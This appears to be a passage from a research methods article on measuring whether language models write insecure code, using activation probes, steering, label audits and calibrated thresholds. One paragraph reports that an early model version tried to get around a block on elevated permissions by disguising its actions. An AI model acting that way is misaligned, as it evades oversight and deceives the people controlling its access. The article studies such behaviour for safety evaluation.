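| Signal present, output insecure (30) | The model's state already favours insecure code before it starts writing | The probe recognises the type of task, or code that is going to fail | Compare tasks of one type; then steer |
| Signal present, output secure (40) | The model registers a risk and avoids it | The probe is wrong, the label is wrong, or this sample was lucky | Audit the label; draw more samples; remove the signal |
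| Signal absent, output insecure (10) | The model doesn't know about the weakness | The model makes the choice later, the probe doesn't cover this weakness, or the label is wrong | Name the weakness in the prompt; probe during generation; audit the label |
| Signal absent, output secure (120) | The model writes safe code without any sign of risk | The task offered no chance for a mistake, or the probe and the label both missed a flaw | Audit a random sample; run exploits |

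The first cell is the easiest to misread. Suppose that 70 of the 200 tasks involve SQL, and that 30 of these lead to insecure programs, compared with 10 of the other 130. A probe that detected only whether a task involves SQL would then produce exactly the counts above. This is a realistic worry, because Melo and colleagues found that probes distinguished types of weakness (median AUROC 0.877) much better than they distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code (peak AUROC 0.648). Testing the probe on the SQL tasks alone would reveal this problem, since such a probe would flag all 70 and couldn't separate the 30 that led to insecure programs from the other 40.

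The security probe could also be predicting which programs will not work. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its solution to a programming task would be correct. The probe had an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and removing the linear effect of length from the activations lowered the probe's AUC only to 0.842. A security probe needs the same control for length, and it should also work when the evaluator includes only functional programs.

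More samples from the same prompts would help explain the 40 secure programs with a signal. If the model writes insecure code in 60% of samples for a prompt, a single sample is secure 40% of the time, and the probe flagged that prompt correctly. Removing the signal is also informative. If the model then writes insecure code for these prompts, the signal was helping it avoid the flaw.

Suppose the audit finds that 8 of these 40 programs are actually insecure. The insecure-code rate then rises from 20% to 24%, and the share of flagged programs that are insecure rises from 43% to 54%. The audit has to cover all four cells, however. Auditing only the two where the probe and the label disagree would overstate the probe's accuracy, because every label corrected there changes to match the probe.

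For the 10 insecure programs without a signal, naming the weakness in the prompt tests whether the model can avoid it. If the model then writes secure code, it may have originally selected the insecure version only when it reached the line in question, as Sternfeld and colleagues suggest for unsafe settings. They predict that probes would detect those flaws better during generation than at the end of the prompt.

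### Why a probe score is not a rate

The probe flags 35% of the programs, although only 20% are insecure, and most of its flags are wrong. With recall $r$, specificity $s$ and base rate $b$, the precision is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + (1-s)(1-b)} = \frac{0.75 \times 0.2}{0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.15}{0.35} \approx 43\%$$

Secure programs outnumber insecure ones four to one, so the quarter of secure programs that the probe wrongly flags outnumber the three quarters of insecure programs that it correctly flags. If the share of insecure programs fell 8 points, from 20% to 12%, the share flagged by the same probe would fall only 4 points, from 35% to 31%, and only 29% of the flagged programs would be insecure.

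The flags are still useful for deciding what to review first. The 70 flagged programs include 30 of the 40 insecure ones, whereas 70 programs picked at random would include about 14.

A probe's score can be read as a probability only if the probe is calibrated, so that, for example, 75% of the programs with a score of 0.75 are insecure. When a probe is trained on contrastive pairs, half of its training programs are insecure. Even if the probe is perfectly calibrated on such data, a score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 that a program is insecure only at that base rate. At a base rate of 20%, the starting odds are 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same program become 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%.

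Raising the threshold makes the probe's flags more reliable, but the probe misses more flaws. If the scores of secure and insecure programs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags only 5% of the secure programs would catch about 38% of the insecure ones. The probe would flag 8 secure and 15 insecure programs, so its precision would be 65%, but it would miss 25 of the 40 insecure programs.

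Setting such a threshold takes dozens of independent secure programs. If the evaluator places it just above the highest score among $n$ of them, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^n$, which falls below 5% only when $n$ reaches 59. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of probes that monitor AI agents, gives the same minimum, but one of its datasets had only 23 independent examples.

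A threshold may also fail on new data. In the same study, a threshold meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% gave false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.67%), more than chance is likely to explain. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of this problem for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, because real users' messages differ from curated test prompts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that its probes were much worse calibrated on some datasets than on others.

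None of these three studies is about code, but there is no obvious reason code probes would avoid the same problem. Wiryadi says the main step still missing before deployment is a calibrated detector with an absolute threshold. Until one exists, evaluators should choose the threshold on tasks similar to the final ones and recheck the false-positive rate on the final group.

### When the model is closed

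Steps 1, 2 and 5 also work for a closed model if the intervention is a change of prompt. BRACE, which names likely risks in the prompt, needs no access to the model's internals. Xu and colleagues also point out that one analysis of a task's risks can be stored and reused for other models, so an evaluator can give every model in a comparison the same list of risks.

For step 3, the evaluator can run an open-weight reviewer model over the finished code and apply a probe to the reviewer's activations. The signal in the table then comes from the reviewer, not from the closed model that wrote the code. If the closed model edits existing code, the evaluator can compare the reviewer's scores before and after the edit.

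A reviewer model's written verdicts need a stability check. Wiryadi cites an experiment by Ullah and others in which trivial edits, such as renaming a variable, reversed the verdicts of GPT-4 and PaLM2 in 17–26% of cases. An evaluator can make several harmless rewrites of each program and count how often the verdict changes. Another option is audit pressure, which compares a reviewer's token probabilities under two prompts.

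The closed model's text sometimes also contains a signal. Morkonda and colleagues found insecure programs in which the model had included a warning comment, such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" These comments are easy to count, and they show that the model can connect this kind of code with a warning, but not that it made the connection before choosing the code.

Outsiders can't do step 4 on a closed model. The nearest substitute is to change one part of the input, such as a neighbouring file, and sample again.

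### Would better exploit tests be more useful?

A sceptic might say that users need to know whether an attacker can break the program, whatever happened inside the model. A successful exploit shows a developer a specific flaw to fix, and testing with exploits works on closed models. On this view, the effort put into probes and steering would do more good if it went into better tests.

The results of Lunghi and colleagues support this. Passing a static analyser's alerts to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash helped on RiskyPy, but on BaxBench it lowered the share of programs that were both functional and secure by 10.3 points. Testing the programs revealed the loss and reading them revealed the cause, so neither required examining activations. In 79 of 83 cases across the models, the code dropped a network setting that the task required, although the prompt gave priority to the task.

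Tests measure a remedy only on the tasks where it is tried. The gain on RiskyPy did not predict the loss on BaxBench. Yan and Yao also found mixed results when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 secure and correct programs. CodeQL flagged fewer programs for three of the five weaknesses, but the flagged share rose from 54.9% to 70.6% for cross-site scripting and from 5.9% to 19.6% for certificate validation.

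This shows that remedies can fail to carry over, but not that internal measurements can predict when they will. Yan and Yao tried to explain why DuoSteer, their method with separate security and correctness directions, worked better for some weaknesses than others. Their explanation, based on the angles between the two directions, fits four of the five weaknesses, but they came up with it after seeing the results, and five cases are very few. The best evidence that an internal remedy can carry over comes from CrypSteer, which kept most of its benefit on kinds of cryptographic misuse left out of its training data. But Lu and colleagues had to label newly generated code to find this out, and a researcher could test a prompt or a fine-tuned model the same way.

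To test the reply more fairly, researchers could use internal measurements to predict which of several remedies will work best on new weaknesses, then compare these predictions with ones based on output rates alone. Until someone shows that internal measurements predict better, exploit tests are a better use of effort for anyone choosing a finished model or checking an application. Internal measurements make more sense for developers who can retrain or steer their models. They may also help with behaviour that appears only under a condition nobody has thought to test, though a probe would need some examples of that behaviour to learn from.

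At least one developer publishes internal measurements alongside behavioural ones, though for deception rather than insecure code. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026, reproduced on GreaterWrong) describes an early version of the model that tried to get around a block on elevated permissions by disguising what it was doing. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active in this and similar episodes, even where the model's text left its intentions unclear. A system card from February 2026 reports that Anthropic suppressed a model's internal representations of evaluation awareness (its recognition that it is being tested) and ran behavioural audits on the steered model, much as in steps 4 and 5.

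*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview analyses, also lists a feature labelled "unsafe/risky code patterns". Measuring code security with this feature would require comparing its activity with audited labels for the code the model writes. It is unclear whether any developer or public evaluator does this.

### What a published evaluation should state

Other researchers can check a combined evaluation if it includes:

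- the exact model version, the system prompt, the temperature, the number of samples per task and, for an open-weight model, the numerical precision
- the source of the tasks, the number of independent ones, the weaknesses they cover and how the evaluator split them into groups
- the definition of "insecure", the version and rules of each analyser or test, and the number of programs that it could not process
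- the size of the label audit, how often reviewers agreed, and the precision and recall that they found
- the counts of functional programs, secure programs and programs that were both, overall and for each weakness, with margins of error that treat samples from one task as related
- the full text of every prompt, including the control prompts
- the model, layer and token that the probe reads, the source of its training labels, the number of settings tried, and the results of the text-only and length controls
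- all four counts in the two-by-two table, the threshold and how the evaluator chose it, and the share of insecure programs in the training data and in the final group
- the heads or layers changed, the strength of the change, the tasks used to choose both, and the results for random heads and directions
- the number of programs that the intervention turned from insecure to secure and from secure to insecure, and the number that stopped working
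- the generated programs and their labels, so that others can apply a different analyser or definition
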